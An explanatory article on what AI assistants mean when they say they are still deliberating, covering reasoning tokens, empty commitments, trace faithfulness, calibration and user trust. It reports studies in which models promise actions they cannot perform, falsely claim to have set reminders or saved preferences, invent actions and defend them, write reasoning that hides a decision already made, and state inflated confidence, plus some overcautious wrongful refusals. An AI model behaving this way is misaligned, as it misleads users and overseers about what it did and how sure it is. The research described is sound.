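# How AI assistants express uncertainty while still deliberating, and what this does to user trust

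## What does it mean for an assistant to say it is still deliberating?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Along with an answer, an assistant sometimes tells the user that it is still evaluating the question, has not decided, or needs more time. Such a statement is a deliberation notice. A person who says this is reporting a state of mind and, usually, promising to return to the question. It is less clear what an assistant is reporting when it says this, or how the statement affects users, who have to decide how much to rely on what it says next.

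Consider a user who earns $82,000 at a firm she likes. A smaller company has offered her $95,000 and wants a reply by Friday. She asks an assistant whether to accept, and it could respond in any of five ways:

- It answers at once: "Yes, take it."
- It pauses, with nothing on the screen but a cursor, and then answers.
- The screen shows the word "Thinking" for half a minute before the answer appears.
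- It gives a provisional answer, meaning an answer now that it marks as open to revision, with what could change it: "On these figures I would accept, unless the new health plan costs you over $1,000 a month more than your present one."
- It replies, "This is a big decision and I need more time to think about it."

The silent pause doesn't indicate that the assistant is deliberating, because a crowded server or a slow connection produces the same silence as a hard question. The "Thinking" label does indicate this, but the app's software usually displays it while the model generates text that the user may not see. The provisional answer and the request for time are both ordinary text from the model. The provisional answer gives the user something to act on by Friday and one thing to look up. The request for time gives her nothing yet, and it implies that work will continue after the reply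 has ended. The immediate answer contains no deliberation notice, though she may well infer something from its speed.

### How a reply comes about

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, producing them one at a time and calculating each from all the text so far. Latency is the wait between the user's message and the reply. Researchers often measure it as the time to first token, which *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines as the interval between submitting a prompt and seeing the first generated token. In that study's software, the text then appeared at 25 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take another 20 seconds. A pause can have little to do with thought. The study's software, for example, held the model's output in memory until a preset number of seconds had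 passed.

Many current models also have a reasoning phase. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes "reasoning tokens", which the model generates in addition to its visible reply to break a problem down and try several approaches. Armin Ronacher's essay *what is reasoning* explains that the model writes into a scratchpad before its final answer, special markers separate the two, and software sends the scratchpad text to a separate stream. This text, or reasoning trace, consists of the same sort of tokens as the answer. Users may see all of it, a summary or nothing. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides it from developers unless they ask for a summary.

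Whether this phase happens depends partly on settings that the user never sees. OpenAI lets developers set the reasoning effort of its GPT-5.6 models anywhere from "none" to "max". According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to running Claude on Amazon's cloud service, Claude almost always reasons first at its default effort and may skip this step on simpler problems at lower settings. So "let me think about this" can come before thousands of reasoning tokens in one product and none in another. OpenAI also advises developers who want text on the screen sooner to have the model write a short preamble before its deeper reasoning, so a notice in the preamble refers to work the model has not yet done.

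All of this happens within one turn. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a turn as everything the assistant does between a user's message and handing control back, including using tools such as a search engine. "Let me check that" is narration within the turn if a search follows. A reply that finishes with "I need more time" ends the turn, and an ordinary chat model does not run again until the user writes. If the woman with the job offer closes her laptop on Wednesday and comes back on Thursday, her assistant has done no thinking in between. Its request for more time was close to an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in its tools or runtime can carry out.

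### What more thinking can settle

Even within a turn, more time helps with only some of what an assistant may be unsure about. It helps when, for example, the user has pasted in both contracts and asks which job pays more over four years, counting bonuses, pension contributions and shares that she receives in stages. Every fact is in the conversation, but the answer is uncertain until the assistant has done the sums.

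*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty that reasoning alone can reduce. Its example is guessing a computer's output. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, the guesser can become more certain by reasoning, without observing anything new. Reasoning alone would not help if the output depended on a coin toss the guesser had not seen, because someone would have to look at the coin.

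Much of what matters about a job offer is like the unseen coin. The assistant does not know whether the user would mind a longer commute, or whether her present employer would match the offer. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, call this underspecification, and point out that training on more data cannot cure it, since the gap lies in what the user has told the assistant. They express it as a formula. The probability of a response $y$, given the conversation $x$, depends on the tasks $t$ that the user might have in mind. For a short list of possible tasks it comes to

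$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x).$$

Suppose the user wants either the most money or the most evenings at home, and nothing so far favours one over the other. The assistant is certain that accepting is better for money and declining is better for evenings. The probability of "accept" is then $1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The assistant has finished reasoning but is still evenly split, and asking the user which they want would settle the answer.

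Planning tasks show how much missing facts can harm an assistant's answer, because a program can check every plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 43 tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff, and withheld facts that only a simulated human operator knew, for instance that one driver had to return by 10:00. The models could ask questions before they planned, but their first plans were still impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they received all the facts at the start. Their questions were also poorly targeted, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of the facts that made no difference to it. No program can check a career decision this way, but missing facts are likely to be a similar problem there, because the person asking is again the one who has the useful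 facts.

Some uncertainty cannot be reduced. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the example of a fair coin: no further context or training data can improve on a forecast of 50% heads. Whether the smaller company will still be in business in five years is partly like that. Specialists call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the line between the two blurs in conversation, where a doubt counts as reducible while the assistant can still ask a useful question and as irreducible once it stops asking. The terms have another weakness for judging a deliberation notice, because "lack of knowledge" covers both a calculation the assistant has yet to do and a fact it has yet to learn.

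Whether "I am still working this out" is appropriate depends on the kind of uncertainty. It suits the four-year pay comparison. If the assistant lacks a fact, it should ask for it. If nobody can know how the company will fare, the assistant can give the odds now, because another minute of thinking won't improve the estimate. Most real questions mix all of these, so an assistant may reasonably think for a while and then ask a question.

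Reasoning models have not reliably kept to this division. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked models questions with a necessary premise removed. Asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2. On school mathematics problems with one number missing, it averaged 3,246 tokens, against 1,226 when the problem was intact, and pointed out the gap in only 16.5% of cases. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning phase, pointed it out in 46.9% of cases, using about 200 tokens. The pattern had exceptions (OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reached 55.7%), and all of these models are now old. But *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same failure more recently. A model may recognize that a question lacks information, go on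 reasoning anyway, and end with an unsupported answer. A "Thinking" label would be accurate during that time, but the user would gain nothing by waiting.

### Trust, reliance and good decisions

Trust is users' attitude that they can depend on the assistant, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Reliance is what users do with the advice, such as adopting, checking or ignoring it. Appropriate reliance, unlike the other two terms, takes into account whether the advice is correct. It means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

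Users can come to trust an assistant more even when its advice has not improved. In an invented example, a user faces ten yes-or-no decisions, and the assistant's advice is right on six of them. The product then starts to show "Thinking" for ten seconds before every reply. The advice stays the same, but the user is impressed and stops second-guessing it.

| | Without the notice | With the notice |
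|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Right advice followed, of 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Good decisions, of 10 | 8 | 6 |

The user's trust has gone up, and they now follow all ten pieces of advice instead of six and make two more bad decisions than before. A study that collected only trust ratings would have counted the notice a success. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this complaint about research on AI-assisted decisions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and kept 22 of the 729 results.

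People can also recognise that one assistant is more accurate than another without relying on it more. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received no feedback on whether the advice was right. They still correctly estimated that the helpful assistant had made fewer false statements than the mixed or unhelpful ones, yet they relied on good and bad assistants alike. When participants did get feedback, ratings and reliance mostly moved together. Ratings therefore give some information about what people have noticed, but they are a poor guide to how people will act on it.

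*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal advice may have no single objectively correct answer. In the job offer example, someone can check the assistant's pay comparison or its reading of a notice period, so we can judge whether the user relies on them appropriately. But there is no established correct answer to whether she should want the job. Experiments that score appropriate reliance need a correct answer to score against, so their results apply only partly to her case.

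### When "80% sure" is right 60 times in 100

An assistant can also state its uncertainty in words or numbers in the reply, which researchers call verbalized uncertainty. Such statements are judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If an assistant labels 100 answers "80% sure" and 80 are right, the label is well calibrated. If only 60 are right, the assistant is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a user who believes the label will accept too many of its answers.

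Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not a single one. One wrong answer labelled "80% sure" doesn't show that an assistant is poorly calibrated, since one in five such answers should be wrong. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and labels every answer "60% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. "I am still thinking" contains no number, so its calibration can't be measured this way. Researchers could instead check whether the answers that follow such a notice are better than the ones the model would have given immediately.

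### Honesty or evasion

People disagree about whether an assistant should say it is still deliberating. Those in favour argue that a user who reads "Yes, take it" will suppose the matter is settled, and if it is not, the assistant's tone has misled her. Saying that it is still deliberating corrects that impression, and people also expect a careful adviser to take time over a serious question. Kirchhof and colleagues think an assistant should tell the user which possibilities remain, why it is unsure between them and what would help to decide.

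The opposing view is that people go to a computer for an answer, so an assistant that keeps saying it is undecided looks incompetent. It may also look evasive, because an assistant that never commits to an answer can never be wrong. The user also has to wait, come back later, or do the checking she had hoped to hand over.

Researchers have found both reactions. Tan and colleagues collected comments from 140 people who had noticed a delay in an assistant's replies. About 45% said the delay made little or no difference to them, and about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical fault, and 7% found the wait frustrating or disruptive. The delay was a silent pause with a pulsing cursor, so these figures are only weak evidence of how users would interpret an explicit statement that the assistant is still deliberating.

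In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from real conversations. After replies with uncertain wording, users were more likely to check the answer ("Are you sure?") and to challenge it, with a small lean towards checking. Defenders of admitted doubt would see that checking as a benefit, while critics would say it passes work back to the customer. The association does not show that the wording caused either reaction, because a difficult question can independently lead the assistant to hedge and the user to question the answer.

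The two sides disagree partly because one considers the quality of the user's decision, while the other considers the user's time and opinion of the product. By either standard, a deliberation notice is valuable to the user only if the assistant is still working when it gives the notice.

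## When is the statement “I need more time” true of a language model?

An assistant that says "I need more time" is telling the truth if two conditions hold. Computation on the question must still be running, or something must be in place to restart it, and that computation must be able to change the answer. A model that keeps writing after its answer is fixed fails the second condition. The first condition fails when a model ends its reply evenly split between two answers and nothing will restart the computation, even though more time could help it decide.

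An ordinary chat model stops running when it finishes its reply, so "I need more time" is false however hard the question is. "Send me both contracts and I'll compare them" can be true, because the user's next message starts the model again.

A reasoning model is still computing while it generates reasoning tokens. It is harder to establish whether those tokens can still change the answer, because the model can keep generating text that compares options after its answer is fixed.

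An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop. It may search and run code for three hours in a single turn before it hands back control, and a message saying that it is still working is accurate for as long as the program runs. An agent with a scheduler, a tool that starts it again at a set time, can also end its turn and come back later. If the woman with the job offer has such an assistant, "I'll look at this again tonight" can be true. Waiting is worthwhile if the assistant will have new information by then, such as the smaller company's answer about its health plan, but if it will only reread the same contracts, it could do that now.

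### Promises that nothing can carry out

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang and colleagues measured how often assistants promise things they have no means of doing. A researcher can judge whether a promise is empty from a single reply, because it depends only on the assistant's tools and when it runs. The assistant may lack the ability ("I'll email you the summary", with no email tool). It may not be running at the time ("I'll remind you tomorrow"). Or somebody else may have to act, and the assistant has no way of asking them ("A colleague will call you back"). "I need more time and will get back to you" is empty for the same reason as the reminder.

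The study also counted two other kinds of reply as failures because they leave the user with the same false belief. In one, an assistant with a reminder tool promises a reminder but never calls the tool. In the other, it claims to have set the reminder ("Done! Reminder set for 9 am") when none exists.

The researchers assembled 293 requests that invite such replies, for example to remind the user about the rent, to report when a software build finishes, or to remember a shellfish allergy for next time. They gave these requests to four open-weight models: Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3, in versions of 8 to 14 billion parameters and with reasoning switched off. They tested each model in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations,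 or a way to pass work to human staff.

With no tools, and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made empty promises in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have completed an action in 8.7%. In another 41.2%, they properly declined or explained how the user could get the result themselves, so they could respond correctly but did so inconsistently. Failures fell to 32.8% with the basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with human staff and 14.8% with the scheduler. False claims were most common with memory, where the models falsely told the user in 10.4% of replies that they had saved a preference.

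Models that had a scheduler did not always use it. Excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder, 7.6% of the promises that needed a call to the scheduler came without one.

The assistant's role mattered too. When the researchers told the models that they were support agents for an energy company, failures without tools fell to 30.6%, but promises that a colleague or a team would act rose from 1.3% of the models' commitments to 27.3%.

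The study then tried three fixes. The one that takes the least computation adds a few facts to the model's instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." A "capability card" also requires the model to call the right tool now or say plainly that it can't do what the user wants. The fix that takes the most computation has a program check every finished reply, and the model rewrites any it flags. The table shows the results for the general-purpose assistant. "Wrongly refused" is the share of requests that the model declined although its scheduler could have served them. The figures for the card and the rewriting are the rates without a fix plus the changes that Tang and colleagues report.

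| | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Wrongly refused, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts about when it runs | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

The facts nearly halved failures where the models couldn't act later, but made no difference where they had a scheduler. A model that knows it won't run overnight still has to schedule the task. The card eliminated most failures in the setup without tools, but more than doubled wrongful refusals in the setup with a scheduler. Rewriting has the best figures of the three fixes in the table, though it raised wrongful refusals slightly with the scheduler and by 5 points in the memory setup. It also requires checking every reply, and the models had to rewrite 29.2% of them. Rewriting stops the model from telling the user there will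 be a reminder, but it doesn't create one.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers ran separately, mostly declined when it had no tools. It failed in only 4.4% of those replies, and it made no false claim of completed action in 5,860 replies. When it had a scheduler, it backed the request with a tool call in 34.8% of replies and often asked the user a question before acting. However, GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every reply in the study, including its own, and it ran with different settings from the other models. Bias toward its own replies probably can't explain the whole gap between 46% and 4%, but the 4.4% figure itself is unreliable.

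The 45.9% also needs some qualification. Two human annotators, who almost always agreed with each other, labelled a sample of the open-weight models' replies. The judge caught 92% of the failures they found, but they considered about 31% of the replies it flagged to be acceptable. Even if all such flags were mistakes, the models failed in at least 31.5% of replies without tools. The rate also depended on the type of request. The 153 requests that the researchers wrote from templates produced failures in 51.7% of replies, compared with 26.2% for requests adapted from voice-assistant commands. Empty promises were much rarer in a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023–24, at an estimated 0.39 per 1,000 replies, because few of those users asked for anything to happen later. In none of the researchers' examples does a user ask the assistant to go away and think. So the study shows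 that small models often fail to account for when they will next run, but it is only indirect evidence of how often an assistant asks for time it can't use.

Users make the same mistake about what an assistant can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) screened 11,429 programming conversations from the same public collection, in which the assistant had no tools. In 450 of them, the user assumed the assistant had an ability it lacked, such as opening a web page or remembering an earlier session. The assistant refused outright in only a minority of cases, and in others it pretended to comply. Among the most common misconceptions, it refused least often when compliance was easiest to fake. Thinking in the background is easy to fake because the user never expects to see it. The assistants in these conversations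 were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the paper also quotes a later technical report which found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often invented actions and defended the inventions when users challenged it.

### Has the model already settled?

A reasoning trace can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In one well-known kind of experiment, researchers slip a hint into the question, and the model changes its answer to fit the hint without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found this in reasoning models too, as Dalton (2026) notes in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same work, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, at first made the traces more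 faithful but never fully faithful.

When a hint influences a model's answer but the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. This omission doesn't show when the model settled on the answer, and a model could be undecided while giving the wrong reasons for its indecision. *Drop the Act* (2026) therefore separates several meanings of faithfulness. A trace is causally faithful if the written steps produced the answer, and logically faithful if they support it. It is temporally faithful if the model stops writing once its answer is recoverable, and this meaning matters most when a model says it needs more time.

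To study when a model settles on an answer, researchers can cut its reasoning short, make it answer immediately, and compare that answer with the one it gives after reasoning in full. This is called forced answering. They can also train a probe, a small program that tries to predict the final answer from the numbers inside the model as it runs. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines the commitment time as the first point at which the model favors its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and does not change later. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the first appearance of the answer. A lead of 800 tokens means the model wrote 800 tokens of apparent deliberation after it had settled on its answer.

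Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning by three open models, on problems in mathematics, logic and science. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its current answer after sentence $i$, their commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

The rise was usually abrupt. On one set of math problems, the largest jump for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the next largest. That model reached the boundary 43–68% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the task, while a version of Gemma 4 often reached it after only 13–23%. After reaching the boundary, the models often kept hedging and rechecking, but their answers stayed the same.

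To test whether the later text had any effect, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence, which seems too strong, since altering half the numbers in those steps changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because a model with corrupted late text could still read all of its correct early text. They also kept only problems on which reasoning had substantially raised the model's confidence, so the figures exclude easy questions that it could answer at once.

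Boppana and colleagues found the most pretence on easy questions. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests, one that mainly requires recall and one of graduate-level science. They compared how well a probe could predict the model's final answer from its internal activations with how well another language model could predict it from the reasoning written so far. On the recall test, the probe was far ahead from the start. On the science test, the two improved together for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was using the reasoning to reach its answer. The tests differed less for GPT-OSS. One recall question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. According to the probe, DeepSeek-R1 was over 90% confident before it wrote anything, but it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

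A model may also have a strong leaning before it starts to reason. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, a probe could tell the two choices apart with a score above 90%, where guessing scores 50%. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. With only two options, some of that agreement could be chance, and reasoning could still have changed the decision in up to a fifth of cases.

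The researchers then pushed the models' internal signal towards the opposite choice, and the written reasoning often justified the resulting choice. In one example, the user asked for a song and the only tool available was a volume control. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. A user reading that trace would have seen what looked like deliberation, although the researchers had imposed the decision.

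### Real changes of mind

The same experiments also showed models changing their answers. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% confidence in an answer to a programming question that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 it considered Python 3, where the rule is different, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to the correct option. The notice "I'm still checking this" would have been true at step 37, even though the model was confident. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often held one or more wrong or temporary answers with fairly high confidence before the boundary and then dropped them. Those traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer.

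Words such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" are some evidence of whether a language model is still deliberating. Boppana and colleagues found that 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a realization or a return to an earlier point in responses where DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in its other responses. In their abstract, they say these moments occur "almost exclusively" where the model's confidence shifts, but a ratio of about two to one is much weaker than that. They also could not show that the words reliably came just before or just after a shift, since the words seemed to follow the shift in some cases and precede it in others.

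There is broader evidence that models use what they write. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models tested, the final answer became more probable as the model received more of its reasoning. The average probability can climb gradually even if each trace has a single abrupt jump, because the jumps come at different places. Dalton took reasoning about addition problems from three training stages of one small model, Olmo 3, and gave each stage's reasoning to the versions from the other stages. All of them did better with text from the final stage, so that text was useful even to versions that hadn't written it.

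Spontaneous second thoughts are a less reliable sign. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million reasoning traces, mostly from small models they had trained themselves. About 6% contained a change of approach. On mathematics problems, their main model was right in 14% of attempts with such a change and 33% of those without. Harder problems explain part of the gap, but about 8 points remained when they compared attempts at the same problem.

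They got a different result when they ran each mathematics problem again with an added instruction to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Some of these changes would have happened in any second attempt, since a model usually picks its words partly at random. Still, the gain suggests that a model can benefit from more work on a question even when the "wait" in its own reasoning is a poor guide to when it needs more work.

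### Checking whether a notice is honest

If a deliberation notice is honest, further reasoning should change the answer more often when the notice appears than when it does not. A developer could test this on a large set of questions. Whenever the assistant gives a notice, the developer makes a copy of it answer immediately, lets the original continue, and records whether the final answer is different. The developer then does the same at comparable points in replies without a notice. The result is a difference between two rates:

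$$D = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{notice}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{no notice}).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the answer changes in 30 of 100 replies with a notice that the assistant needs more time, and in 3 of 100 without one. Then $D = 0.30 - 0.03 = 0.27$, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.10, and the assistant is giving the notice on questions where more reasoning is more likely to change the answer. If the counts were 4 and 3, it would be asking for time almost at random. Even with 30 changes, 70 of the 100 users who waited would get the same answer they could have had immediately. That doesn't make the notice false, because it only tells them that the answer might change.

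This test doesn't work for a "Thinking" label that appears on every reply, because there are no replies without the label for comparison. The label may accurately describe the computation, but users can't tell from it which questions are still open.

In this test, the developer should also force a second immediate answer at each point and see how often it differs from the first, because a model asked the same thing twice may give different answers by chance. Interrupting the model may also produce a worse answer than it would have given if it had planned to stop there. Comparisons must be made at matching points in the reasoning, because answers change more easily early than late. The final answer may not reflect a useful change, since a model can reach a better line of reasoning and then abandon it, as *AhaPro* (2026) illustrates.

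More reasoning can also change an answer for the worse. In the invented example, 18 of the 30 changes might turn a wrong answer into a right one, 5 might do the reverse, and 7 might replace one wrong answer with another, for a net gain of 13 correct answers. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's mathematics experiment, nearly a third of the switches between right and wrong answers went from right to wrong. A notice that the model is still undecided can therefore be true even if its next answer is worse.

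*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest real figures. The study compared each candidate answer in a reasoning trace with the next one, using eight reasoning models on mathematics problems. In over 90% of cases, the model either stayed correct or repeated the same wrong answer. Corrections of a wrong answer mostly accounted for under 2% of cases. The text after the first candidate answer used 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures don't give a value for $D$, because there is no matching set of replies without rechecking, and they concern text inside the trace, not a notice to the user. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, so an assistant that turned this rechecking into notices would say "I need more time" mostly on the questions where it needed extra time least.

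## Is an assistant's stated uncertainty accurate, and does more reasoning improve it?

If an assistant could estimate how likely its current answer is to be right, it could say it is still deliberating only when a question needs more time. The user could use the same estimate to decide how much to rely on the answer.

### Three ways to estimate confidence

Suppose the woman with the job offer has pasted in both contracts, and the assistant concludes that the smaller company pays more over four years. A developer can assess the model's confidence in three ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so the developer can look up the probability of the tokens in the answer. The developer can also ask the model the question ten times and count how often it reaches the same conclusion. The third way is to use the confidence the model states in its reply,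 which is called verbalized uncertainty. In a hypothetical case, the token probability is 99%, six of the ten attempts agree, and the stated confidence is 90%.

These numbers differ because they measure different things. The token probability depends on all the text so far, including the reasoning. Once the model has written "so the smaller company pays $9,000 more", it will almost certainly name the smaller company next, even if the calculation was poor. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that the token probabilities of a small reasoning model's answers differed from its actual accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. They attribute this to the model usually having committed to an answer while reasoning.

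Repeated attempts avoid this problem because each one starts from scratch, but ten attempts take about ten times as much computation. They also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If it always misreads a clause about bonuses, all ten attempts will give the same wrong answer.

A model's stated confidence is text like the rest of its reply, so it depends on what training has taught the model to write. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. The same paper cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal signal related to being right is separate from the one related to stated confidence. A model may therefore contain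 useful information about its own errors that never reaches the user. Stated confidence is still the most widely usable of these three signals, because companies often withhold token probabilities.

### Scoring a stated confidence

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

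$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Imagine two assistants that are each right 70% of the time. One says "95% sure" with every answer and the other says "70% sure". Their scores are

$$0.7\,(0.95-1)^2 + 0.3\,(0.95-0)^2 = 0.2725,$$

$$0.7\,(0.70-1)^2 + 0.3\,(0.70-0)^2 = 0.21.$$

The second assistant scores better, though it is right no more often than the first. An assistant that is right a share $a$ of the time and always states confidence $q$ scores $a(1-a) + (q-a)^2$. The second term is the penalty for misstating its confidence, here $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, and is zero only when $q = a$.

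A third assistant, also right 70% of the time, can beat both by varying its confidence. It says "90% sure" on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and "50% sure" on another 50, of which 25 are right. Two further measures show what it does better. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

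| Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 0.2725 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 50% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.74 |

Brier scores are hard to compare between assistants of different accuracy. An assistant that guesses at random among four options and always says "25% sure" scores 0.1875, which is better than the 0.21 scored by an assistant that is right 70% of the time and always says "70% sure".

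### How accurate are current models?

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on this measure, using 200 four-option questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, some required exact recall of a well-known book, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. It was right 55% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 34 percentage points on average.

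The researchers also report that five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing labelled "25% sure", but this comparison overstates the problem. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, scored 0.191 (lower is better) with an accuracy of 67%. An assistant with that accuracy that said "67% sure" every time would have scored worse, at 0.220, even though its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

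Newer models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so the number was little help to users in deciding which answers to check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the test and mildly overconfident on the version with buried evidence.

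These studies asked for a number, which ordinary chatbot users rarely do. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study by TRT Haber. But when Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy, several correctly said 2025 on some days and wrongly said 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether their answers were correct or out of date. Someone who asked only once therefore had no warning that the answer might be wrong.

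### Why training can reward a confident guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of this overconfidence to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Training models to do well on such tests therefore trains them to guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

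"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts. The nine tests also penalize a model for asking a question. If one of them included the woman's question about her job offer, an assistant would score zero for asking whether she cared more about money or free evenings, or for saying "I need more time".

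Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, an error costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, which does not match its own formula.) At 80% confidence, answering earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, so the model should answer. At 70% it loses $0.2$, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

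Human ratings, like test scores, can encourage overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and that training then reproduces this preference. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive to guess exists, but they don't measure how much of today's overconfidence it causes. Developers can also train models with different rewards from those used on public leaderboards.

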